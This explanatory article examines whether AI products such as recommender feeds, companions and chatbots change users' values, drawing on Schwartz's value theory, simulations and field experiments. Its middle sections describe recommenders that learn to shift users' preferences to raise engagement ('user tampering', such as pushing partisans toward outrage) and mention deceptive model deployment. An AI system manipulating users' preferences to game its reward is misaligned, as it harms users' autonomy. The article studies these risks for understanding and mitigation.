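# How AI systems could change what people value: recommender systems, companions, workplace agents and therapy-style chatbots

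## What does it mean for a product to change someone's values?

Values are the priorities, such as achievement, security or care for others, that guide a person's choices across many situations. People form them partly from what they see, whom they talk to and what they do all day. AI products are now part of all three. They pick the videos people watch, act as friends and counsellors, and do a growing share of office work. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to ask whether these products change what their users care about, and how to tell if they do.

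Dana, an invented example, teaches at a secondary school and spends Thursday evenings at a food bank. She installs a short-video app, and her feed soon fills with people who make money reselling clothes online. A year later she has left the food bank, runs a small shop from her spare room and would like to give up teaching. She clearly wants different things, but it is less clear whether her values have changed.

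The videos may not have changed Dana's values. Her rent may have gone up, or she may care about other people as much as before and have decided that a shop will pay for her mother's care. For this to count as a change of values, the new priority would have to show in choices unrelated to shops or videos, such as how she treats a friend in trouble. Something else would have to matter less to her than it did, because priorities are relative. The change would have to last through a few months without the app. The app would also have to be the cause, meaning that Dana would have different priorities if she had never installed it.

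### Belief, attitude, preference, habit and value

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as Dana's new belief that a beginner can live off reselling clothes. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as the low opinion she now has of her school. A preference ranks particular options. For example, she would rather pack parcels than sort tins on a Thursday. A habit is something a person does on cue and with little thought, such as opening the app before getting out of bed. Dana's values would have changed if she now put success and money above care for others across her decisions, such as which job to take, where to go on holiday and which party to vote for.

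These can change separately. A new belief can reverse a preference without changing any values, as in the version where the shop pays for her mother's care. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe what people want as layers, from momentary urges through practical goals and identity up to abstract values, and these layers can conflict at the same moment. So a study may find that users of a feed change their minds about a policy, which is a change in attitude, or that they scroll for longer, which is a change in habit. Neither result by itself is evidence that their values changed.

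Values and attitudes are connected, though. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz cites a European survey from 2002–3 that asked more than 35,000 people whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who put a high priority on tradition and conformity tended to disagree, while those who cared more about pleasure, or about tolerance and the welfare of all, tended to agree. Several values can influence a single attitude like this one, and each of them also influences many other attitudes. A real change in someone's values should therefore change their answers to many questions at once, including questions about topics the product never addressed.

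### Schwartz's circle

Most research on values uses Schwartz's theory, which defines them as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. The original 1992 version had ten values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided these into nineteen, which fall into four higher-order groups.

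| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction in thought (freedom to develop one's own ideas); self-direction in action (freedom to decide what one does); stimulation (excitement and novelty); hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by society's standards); dominance (power over people); resources (power through money and goods); face (protecting one's public image) |
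| Conservation | Personal security; societal security; tradition; conformity to rules; interpersonal conformity (not upsetting people); humility (a sense of one's own smallness) |
| Self-transcendence | Dependability (being someone friends can rely on); caring (devotion to one's own circle); concern (equality and justice for all); nature; tolerance |

The theory arranges the nineteen values in a circle. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together. For example, a person who chases success will often gain power too. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as when time and effort spent getting ahead are hard to spend on people who need help. The borders are not sharp, so hedonism has something in common with self-enhancement, face lies between power and security, and humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence.

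The circle also divides into values with a personal focus, which concern outcomes for oneself, and values with a social focus, which concern outcomes for other people or for institutions. Researchers often treat openness and self-enhancement as the personal half and conservation and self-transcendence as the social half. This is a simplification, because Schwartz and colleagues put personal security on the personal side even though it belongs to conservation.

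They tested the scheme on 6,059 people in ten countries. The data supported the distinction between the nineteen values and mostly supported their order around the circle. Almost two thirds of the participants were university students, so the fit for everyone else is less certain. The circle is useful here because it predicts which values should fall when others rise. If achievement and resources have risen in Dana's ranking, caring and concern should have dropped.

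### The questionnaire

The standard instrument is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), which has 57 one-sentence portraits of other people, three for each value. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* quotes one: "It is important to her to care for nature". Respondents rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Researchers infer respondents' values from these ratings, so respondents don't have to name their values themselves.

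A value's raw score is the average of its three answers. Some respondents give high marks to everything, so researchers subtract each person's average across all the portraits from that score. If Dana's achievement answers average 4.7 and all her answers average 4.2, her priority for achievement is +0.5. If both averages rose by 0.5 over the next year, to 5.2 and 4.7, that priority would not change.

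Corrected scores add up to roughly zero, so a rise in one value's score pushes others down. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) discuss this side effect of the correction in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, an experiment on conversations with chatbots. A drop in Dana's score for caring could mean that she cares less about people, or that she cares as much as before but has become more ambitious. The uncorrected answers help to tell the two apart.

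### How stable values normally are

Adults' values change slowly. *A Systematic Literature Review of Longitudinal Studies Assessing Schwartz's Value Orientations* covers 25 groups of adults who answered Schwartz's questions at least twice. Their rank-order stability was moderate to high, meaning that people who cared more about security than others did at the first survey mostly still did at the next. This held even through potentially life-changing transitions, and the changes that did occur were small.

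In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used long-running German surveys and found that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than in youth. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, only a handful of studies have followed the same adults over time, and most of those lasted between three months and three years.

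*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists the usual causes of value change: upheavals such as war or economic crisis, physical ageing, and life events such as marriage, parenthood or retirement. According to Schwartz, people come to care more about what they can readily attain and less about what they cannot. Workers whose jobs give them freedom of choice, for instance, come to value self-direction more and conformity less. Power and security are exceptions, and matter more to people who lack them. A product that makes some goals easy and others hard might plausibly have the same kind of effect, although Schwartz's examples are jobs, wealth and children.

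Against this baseline, a large reordering of Dana's values within a year would be unusual and would need explaining. A small one would be hard to distinguish from the effects of turning forty or of a bad year at school, unless someone compared her with similar people who never had the app.

### Experiments and effect sizes

Comparing users with non-users can mislead, because people choose their products. Dana may have lingered on videos about reselling because she was already restless. In a randomised experiment, researchers use something like a coin toss to decide who gets the product. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, including in restlessness, so a later difference too large to be chance is an effect of the assignment.

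Researchers usually give the size of such a difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers ordinarily vary. If scores on a value have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and a product raises them by 0.4 points, the effect is 0.5 SD. That would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 69% of the original scores. By convention, 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

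Suppose researchers tell 1,000 people to delete an app for a month and 300 of them keep using it. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being told to delete the app, so it includes the 300. If deleting the app shifts the 700 who comply by 0.2 SD and the other 300 don't change, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 SD. Leaving out the 300 would undo the random assignment, since people who can't give up an app probably differ from people who can. But including them means the figure may understate how the product affects someone who uses it or stops using it.

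### What happens when researchers try to change values

*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments that tried to change how important people found particular values. Most succeeded, generally with small to medium effects. In one, participants spent 30 minutes reading evidence that people are kinder than most of us suppose, ticking off helpful things they had done, and writing an essay to persuade others that kindness matters. Their self-transcendence values rose by 0.53 SD, and a separate test four weeks later still found an effect of 0.43. In another, participants saw a made-up ranking of values, supposedly by their peers, and wrote about why those peers esteemed the top value. They then rated that value higher and the opposite values lower, as the circle predicts. Ten pictures were enough to shift the values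 of people with both a Western and a Chinese cultural background, who leaned toward personal values after Western images and toward social values after Chinese ones, by about 0.4 SD each way.

These results show that people's *reported* priorities are fairly easy to change for an hour. They are much weaker evidence of lasting change, which Russo and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem. Only two of the studies followed people for weeks or months. In the one with a three-month follow-up, the increase lasted for only three values, and the reviewers suspect that Japanese politics at the time may have helped. Most participants were undergraduates in laboratories, and failed experiments may not have been published.

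The difference between a momentary and a lasting shift in values matters for every product discussed here. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's underlying hierarchy of values, which changes over years, from the priorities active during a particular judgement, which respond to context. In their experiment, a chatbot conversation shifted those active priorities, but the effect had faded by the next task. Even a momentary shift can decide a choice made while it lasts. The reviewers of the 25 experiments think lasting change probably takes steady repetition in daily life. A product that people open every day can provide that repetition, which laboratories can rarely do.

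### Four kinds of product

A recommender system, such as Dana's feed, is software that chooses and orders what each user sees on a platform like YouTube or TikTok. It usually does this by predicting engagement, which is measured by clicks, time spent and return visits, among other things.

AI companions are chatbots that people use as a friend, partner or confidant. Some, like Replika, are made for this, and others are general chatbots that users begin to treat that way. The relationship can last for months and take up time that users would otherwise spend with other people.

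Workplace AI includes assistants that draft emails and AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf. Both change which parts of a job the person still does and who they do them with.

Therapy-style chatbots include apps made for mental health support and general chatbots that people use for it. Such support is meant to change the user in some way, and people often come to it wanting that change. The same general chatbot can draft a person's report, keep them company and talk them through a divorce, all in one day.

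### Five routes to change

In *Dual Route to value change*, the psychologists Bardi and Goodwin list ways that values change: priming by cues in the environment, adaptation to new surroundings, identification with a person or group, the wish to stay consistent with oneself, and direct persuasion. Some of this change happens automatically, and some takes conscious effort. AI products draw on the same processes through five routes. A parent or an employer might also use any of these routes, so finding that a product uses one does not settle whether the change is legitimate.

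**Selecting what people see.** A feed full of resellers keeps money on Dana's mind every morning. The effect of a single such cue wears off, but the feed repeats it. The feed also gives her a skewed picture of what other people care about, and the experiment with the made-up ranking suggests that this picture matters.

Chatbots can try to persuade people, and values may be surprisingly open to argument. Russo and colleagues describe a hypothesis that people absorb their values without ever having to defend them, and so have few reasons ready; merely asking people to list reasons for or against a value could change how they rated it. A chatbot can also tailor its arguments to the listener. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had an AI model predict 20 people's answers to the PVQ-RR values questionnaire from a month of their casual chats with a companion chatbot. The predictions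 agreed moderately well with their actual answers, though they overstated self-direction and understated tradition.

**Rewards** such as likes, praise and a chatbot's ready agreement encourage people to repeat whatever earned them. This first forms a habit and may then change what people want, since people often value an option more after choosing it. Kanwal and Tran report that this happens most when the original preference was weak or uncertain.

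**Replacing a human relationship or activity.** A product can change someone's values this way without conveying any message. Dana spent Thursday evenings at the food bank with people who saw helping as normal and expected her to turn up. If people adapt to their surroundings and take on the values of those they identify with, an app that fills those evenings could change her values simply by taking her away from that group. An AI companion that replaces a friend could do the same.

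An AI system may change a person's values by making decisions for them. For example, a manager who lets an AI agent decide which complaint deserves a generous answer no longer weighs kindness against cost. Kanwal and Tran draw on a tradition in philosophy and psychology, from John Dewey onwards, which holds that people discover what they want partly by acting and seeing what happens. People who hand over such decisions have fewer chances to learn this way, and may gradually adopt the system's priorities as their own. Bardi and Goodwin's list does not include this route.

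## Why would a system trained for engagement change its users' preferences?

Dana's video feed runs on a cycle of four steps. Software predicts how likely she is to watch, like or click each available video, puts the videos with the highest predictions at the top, and records what she does with them. Engineers then retrain the software on her behaviour and that of millions of other people.

Engagement can rise in two ways. The software can get better at predicting what Dana already likes, or Dana can come to like things that are easier to supply. The second can happen without any step in this cycle explicitly involving Dana's preferences or anyone at the company wanting them to change. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a performance measure sets a goal without restricting how it is reached. If a change in the users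 raises the score, training can favour it just as it favours a better prediction. The paper adds that such changes can be welcome. A good collision warning in a car also changes its own data, because drivers heed it and crash less.

How strongly training favours changing users depends on how far ahead the system optimises. A myopic recommender picks the item with the best immediate result, while a long-horizon recommender aims for the best total over many later interactions. Long-horizon recommenders usually use reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and comes to repeat those that lead to high total reward. Over a long horizon, changing someone's taste can increase total clicks even if it reduces them at first.

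### A feed with two kinds of post

Suppose a feed shows one post per round, either calm or outraged. A user clicks calm posts with probability 0.30, however many she sees. She starts out clicking outrage posts with probability 0.20, but each one she sees raises that by 0.05, up to a ceiling of 0.60. These are the clicks to expect from each kind of feed:

| Rounds | Calm posts only | Outrage posts only |
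|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 10.2 |

Over four rounds, the outrage posts bring 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.35 = 1.10 clicks. The probability of a click reaches 0.60 by the ninth post and stays there for the other eleven. A system that maximises clicks over four rounds will therefore show calm posts, and one that maximises them over 20 rounds will show outrage, even if the number of rounds is the only difference in their code.

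The same 20 outrage posts are worth only 20 × 0.20 = 4.0 by the user's starting taste, less than the 6.0 for calm posts, but they are worth 12.0 by the taste she ends up with. Her starting and final tastes rank the two feeds differently, and counting clicks does not settle which ranking is right.

The result also depends on the assumption that seeing outrage posts makes the user more likely to click on them. If each post instead bored her a little and lowered her click probability, no planning horizon would make outrage worth showing. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, mention evidence that people do tire quickly of very similar content, but they assume in their model that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. High ratings are then almost trivial to get, because the system can find anything the user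 mildly likes and repeat it until she loves it. Such ratings would be poor evidence that the system had discovered what she wanted. Dean and Morgenstern show that a recommender could instead choose a mix of items that leaves her preferences roughly where they started, provided the catalogue is varied enough.

### User tampering

In the two-post feed, simple arithmetic shows which plan earns the most engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether an ordinary learning algorithm would arrive at such a plan by itself. Their simulated feed recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Citing research on political polarisation, they assumed that articles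 from the opposing side make partisans more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a rate of 75%. The algorithm received a reward for each click, and nothing in its inputs described this effect.

After training, the algorithm treated all partisan users in much the same way. During roughly the first quarter of a session, it used its recommendations to identify the user's side. In the second quarter it mostly recommended the *opposite* side, which earned few clicks but made the user more partisan. In the second half it recommended the user's own side, which now earned more clicks. Centrists, whose tastes it could not shift, got centrist articles. The same three stages appeared with types of partisan user that were absent from the training.

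Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. This can happen without anyone intending it.

They also tried a cruder policy, which recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept recommending whichever had done best. It got a similar number of clicks, so tampering gained little, yet repeated training runs kept converging on tampering. A company would first have to notice such a strategy, but could then probably drop it without losing many clicks.

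One apparent remedy is to reward the recommender using a model of the user's initial preferences, so that changing those preferences would not increase its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people's preferences also change on their own. Someone who developed an interest in politics would keep getting recommendations chosen for a person without that interest.

The simulation shows that an algorithm can find and exploit a weakness in its users. It isn't evidence that real users have this weakness, because the researchers built it into the simulated ones. The researchers use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, but a simulated user consists of three click probabilities, so the result applies at most to preferences.

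### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies estimate such shifts before they release a recommender. Because only choices can be observed, not preferences, the method trains a neural network on records of what users saw and what they picked. The network estimates a user's current preferences from her history, and an assumed rule about how people choose turns that estimate into a prediction of her next choice. To predict a new recommender's effects, researchers run it on simulated users, add each simulated choice to the user's history, and track how the estimated preferences change.

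To tell which shifts are bad, Carroll and colleagues compare them with "safe shifts" that they trust not to be very harmful, rather than defining a bad shift directly. One safe shift is no change from the user's starting preferences. The other is whatever change would happen under a feed of random items, which they use to approximate having no recommender. They work out how much the user would have valued the items she chose if she had these safe preferences. If that is far below the engagement the recommender got, the shift deserves suspicion.

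The same quantities can be used in training. The penalised recommender maximises the equally weighted sum of three scores, which measure the value of its items under the user's current preferences, her starting preferences and the preferences she would have had with the random feed. Engagement that comes only from altered preferences no longer produces a high total.

They tested this on simulated users whose preferences were positions on a circle. Users chose more predictably in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement there.

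| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement by driving users towards one region, where they picked things they had placed no value on at the start. The myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less far. The penalty largely prevented the shift, but it reduced engagement by about 30% for the long-horizon recommender and about 8% for the myopic one.

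These figures come from training and scoring with full access to the simulated users. A real company would have to rely on the learned model, which makes mistakes. When the researchers trained an unpenalised recommender on the learned model, the model's estimate of the recommender's three scores combined was 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised recommender well ahead.

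The researchers chose a setting in which long-horizon training would exploit the incentive, and they wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". They use "preferences" to mean whatever drives a user's next choice, which is quite different from a value such as achievement or care for others. The random feed is also an odd standard, because someone who discovers opera through good recommendations and loves it for life would count as a suspicious case.

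### Which version of the person should a system serve?

The opera lover example shows that the penalty doesn't settle whose judgement a system should follow when it helps to change a person's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask this question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theory videos and rates each one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at +100. If a system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, its total is −100 after the first video, zero after the second and positive from the third onwards. They prove a general version for a simple case with two sets of preferences, in which a user who moves to the second set cannot return to the first. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, every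 optimal policy causes the change over a long enough horizon. In the two-post feed, the best average is 0.60 after the change and 0.30 without it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules that a designer might give the system instead, and find a fault in each.

| Rule | What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each moment's result, by the person's preferences at that moment | It pays to make the person easier to satisfy |
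| Final | All results, by the preferences the person ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | All results, by the preferences the person started with | The person may get stuck with old preferences, or become unhappy later |
| Natural shifts | All results, by the preferences the person would have had without the system | The system cannot help anyone improve on those preferences |
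| Constrained real-time | As for real-time, but only with policies that leave preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic | The next result only | Clickbait still pays, and the system becomes less capable |
| Privileged | All results, by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to decide which set that is |
| Unambiguous improvement | Results that every version of the person finds at least as good as having no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

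In the two-post feed over 20 rounds, the real-time rule selects outrage (10.2 against 6.0), and so does the final rule (12.0 against 6.0). The initial rule selects calm (6.0 against 4.0). The initial rule can keep serving a preference that the person has since lost, even though it seems safest here. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he would hate it once he became one. A system that followed the initial rule would push him into poetry and keep him there.

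Designers can't choose the right rule by mathematics alone. If the example involved exercise instead of conspiracy theories, and a reluctant Bob became a keen runner, the numbers could stay the same while the influence started to look like help. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either restrict themselves to changes that every version of a person would accept, and so perhaps do very little, or make a moral judgement about which influence is acceptable. A person's own wishes about which preferences to have could help with that judgement, but the framework has no direct way to represent those wishes.

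### The power to steer

An incentive to change people matters little unless a company is able to do so. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure that ability. A firm's performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by changing its algorithm. Researchers choose which people and which behaviour to look at, such as the hours that viewers spend on one kind of video. If the most influential change available to a firm would move half of its viewers by two hours a week and have no effect on the rest, its performative power would be one hour a week. Because the definition takes the largest effect, any effect that researchers measure is a lower bound on the firm's performative power.

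Hardt and colleagues use the measure to separate learning, in which a firm fits its model to people as they are, from steering, in which it chooses its model partly for the behaviour the model will bring about. A firm can steer without any theory of its users by running A/B tests, which are randomised experiments on different versions of a product. They prove that a firm's performative power limits how much it can gain from steering beyond what it would get from learning, so a firm with little power gains little by steering.

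They also find, in a theoretical model, that personalisation increases a monopoly's power, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes can end up with none. This suggests that competition would protect people who knowingly adapt to an algorithm, such as video makers who change the length of their videos to rank higher. The model is less informative about viewers whose tastes drift without their noticing. A platform may also change what people do without changing their preferences. If Dana watches more cookery videos because they sit at the top of her screen, she may stop when the order changes.

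### Do real recommenders look ahead?

Critics of the incentive argument reply that most deployed recommenders are myopic, meaning that they choose whatever the user is most likely to engage with now. In the two-post feed, such a system would never start showing outrage, because the user is less likely to engage with it (0.20) than with the other post (0.30). In 2022 Carroll and colleagues agreed that recommenders had traditionally been myopic, but described long-horizon training as a growing trend and named YouTube and Meta among the companies working on it.

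This is a good objection to the idea that a typical feed follows a three-stage plan like the one in the tampering simulation, but a myopic feed can still change preferences. Suppose the user sees three outrage posts by chance, and her probability of clicking on such posts rises to 0.35. A myopic system will then show her only outrage, even though its objective did not reward the change in her preferences.

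A system with a short horizon can also favor misleading headlines, because it counts the clicks they win now but not the trust they lose later. Carroll and colleagues (2024) report that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons, and that the change reduced clickbait. They warn that a longer horizon might also reward a system for encouraging addictive use, so no horizon is safe in general.

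The stronger reply to the critics is that a recommender with myopic code can still end up with a policy that takes account of long-run effects. This can happen through the measure it predicts, retraining and A/B tests.

Carroll and colleagues report that in 2016 YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, picking each to maximise predicted watch time over the whole session, including what the user watched afterwards. They prove that, under idealised conditions, repeatedly retraining on a measure like this leads to the same policy as full reinforcement learning.

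The two-post feed shows how that could work. Suppose the system starts by showing calm posts, apart from rare random trials. It scores each candidate by the clicks it predicts on that post and the next 19, and picks the post with the highest score. At the first retraining, outrage scores higher only for users who have already seen at least three outrage posts, because only they click outrage more often than calm. The system begins to show those users outrage. The next batch of data includes people who had seen two outrage posts, got a third in a random trial and then clicked many more. Outrage now scores higher for users who have seen two. After two more retrainings, it scores higher for users who have seen none, and the feed shows outrage from the start.

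The proof assumes accurate predictions and users whose responses stay the same from one retraining to the next. Real platforms can't guarantee either, and they filter and reorder their feeds to add variety. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues wrote that no one had yet studied how much all this weakens the effect in practice.

A/B tests can have the same effect without any long-run prediction. If a company tests a calm feed against an outrage feed and keeps the one with more clicks, it will keep the calm feed after a test of four rounds but the outrage feed after a test of 20. A test that counts how many users are still active after a month rewards any shift in preferences that keeps them coming back, and can penalise one that drives them away.

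Krueger and colleagues simulated a similar kind of selection. They trained 20 news recommenders, each to predict only the current click, and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this selection, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests moved faster and further than without it. The extra movement appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weak systems cannot exploit the opportunity to change users' interests. The mix of users also changed faster, and one type typically came to dominate, because the simulated users used the service less when they disliked what it showed them. Average tastes on a real platform could likewise shift because some people use it less, even if no individual's tastes change.

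As a remedy, they also tried rotating the recommenders between groups of users so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in their simplest tests but not in the news simulation. As in the tampering study, the researchers had programmed how users would respond, and here users' interest in a topic always rose after they saw an article about it. The experiment is evidence that selection can speed up such a drift, but it doesn't show whether real readers' interests drift at all.

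Together, a proof, a small simulation and second-hand accounts of one platform make it plausible that retraining and testing push some feeds towards changing users' preferences. They are much weaker evidence that any platform has changed what its users want, and they provide no estimate of the size of any change.

The simulated feeds date from 2020 to 2022, and their users are far simpler than real people. Since then, engineers have trained large feeds directly for long-run use. The 2024 paper cites *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023), by Cai and colleagues, as an example. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) extends the theoretical work on steering to firms that disclose one model and deploy another, which would make their influence harder to judge from outside. Field experiments on real feeds can measure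 how people respond to what a feed shows them, which the simulations had to assume.

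## Do recommended feeds change what people care about?

Researchers have randomly assigned tens of thousands of real users to different feeds and then asked them what they think. Nearly all of these experiments are about politics. They mostly measured opinions about policies and feelings about parties, and only occasionally what people consider important.

### Switching the algorithm off: Facebook and Instagram

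During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to study what happens when an algorithm no longer ranks people's feeds. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random sample of consenting users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, and left the others on the usual algorithm. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

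With the new feeds, people spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. Yet over the three months of the study, there was no significant change in their views on political issues, their political knowledge or their affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one). The samples were large enough to detect an effect on affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 SD.

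In a second experiment during the same election, Nyhan and colleagues kept Facebook's algorithm but cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for a random group among 23,377 users (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). This group saw more posts from the other side and less uncivil language. None of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance changed measurably, including how extreme people's views were and how they rated the candidates.

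These results are strong evidence of what happens when an algorithm stops or changes, but weaker evidence of its earlier effects, because the participants had already been using it. If a feed changed someone's opinions in 2016, a different feed in 2020 would not necessarily change them back.

### Switching it on: X in 2023

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both directions. In 2023, X let its users choose between a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they did not follow. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. The experiment lasted about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed it. About 85%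 said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

At the start, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers therefore ran two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, they compared those who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched it off with those who kept it. The table gives the intention-to-treat effects in standard deviations, with an asterisk on those that are statistically significant.

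| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| Index of all policy and news attitudes | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
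| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 | +0.01 |

An effect of 0.12 SD would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 55% of the original scores. Of those who switched the algorithm on, 25% considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The true effect on the index could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21 SD. Republicans and Independents seem to account for nearly all of the effect, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

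The result on policy priorities bears most directly on what people care about. Participants ranked policy areas by importance, and those who switched the algorithm on gave more weight to areas that Republicans tend to emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime. This might be because they had come to value security more in general, or just because they had read a lot about crime that month. The survey did not include a general questionnaire about values, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

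### Why the direction of the switch might matter

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see on the chronological and algorithmic feeds. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of the algorithmic one. The algorithm raised the share of posts from political activists from 22% to 27%, of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, and of liberal posts from 32% to 33%. The algorithmic feed was thus slightly more conservative, though it still contained about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones.

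Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people chose to follow explain much of the result. Of those who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched it off kept following the same kinds of account as before. The researchers also calculated that, after seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout.

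The same thing could happen to Dana. If her app introduces her to six resellers and she follows them all, a chronological feed will keep showing her their posts. Switching off the algorithm would not undo its earlier influence on whom she chose to follow.

If people keep following the accounts an algorithm led them to, that could reconcile the X and Meta experiments. Both found that switching the algorithm off left political attitudes unchanged, and the X estimate was precise enough to rule out a reversal anywhere near as large as 0.12 SD. But if people keep those accounts, switching the algorithm off is a poor test of whether it ever influenced them. The better test is to switch it on for people who have not been using it, as the X experiment did with 1,206 people.

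The difference could also reflect who used the chronological feed. Those people had chosen it over the default, and they were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the rest. The results held when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. A desire for control, for example, might lead a person both to avoid the algorithm and to react differently to it. The evidence on following is also more limited than the evidence for the main result, because only 556 of the 1,206 people shared their account names.

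No one in the experiment switched the algorithm on and later off again. There is good evidence that people keep the accounts they follow, but it is an inference that they also keep the opinions. The direction of the effect may also be particular to X in 2023, less than a year after Elon Musk bought it. Under another owner or in another year, the algorithm might shift opinions to the left, or not at all.

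### What engagement ranking selects, and whether people want it

A feed's influence would be less worrying if it only gave people more of what they would choose on reflection. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter (now X) did this in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

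The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier (0.47 SD) than those shown in date order, and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD). After reading them, people said they felt worse about the other side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). Earlier tests inside Twitter had found that people spend more time on the algorithmic feed. In this study, people said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall than those in date order (0.06 SD), but they wanted the political tweets it chose less (0.18 SD).

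Ranking by stated wishes has its own problems. Reordering the same tweets by what each person said they wanted reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The findings also rest on people's immediate reactions to single tweets, and people may answer differently when a survey keeps asking how each tweet made them feel about their opponents.

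Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested whether seeing more or fewer hostile posts on X for a week changes how people feel about the other party in general. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as the pages loaded, so the researchers didn't need X's permission. A language model scored each political post on eight markers, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and posts with at least four counted as hostile. Before the experiment, hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

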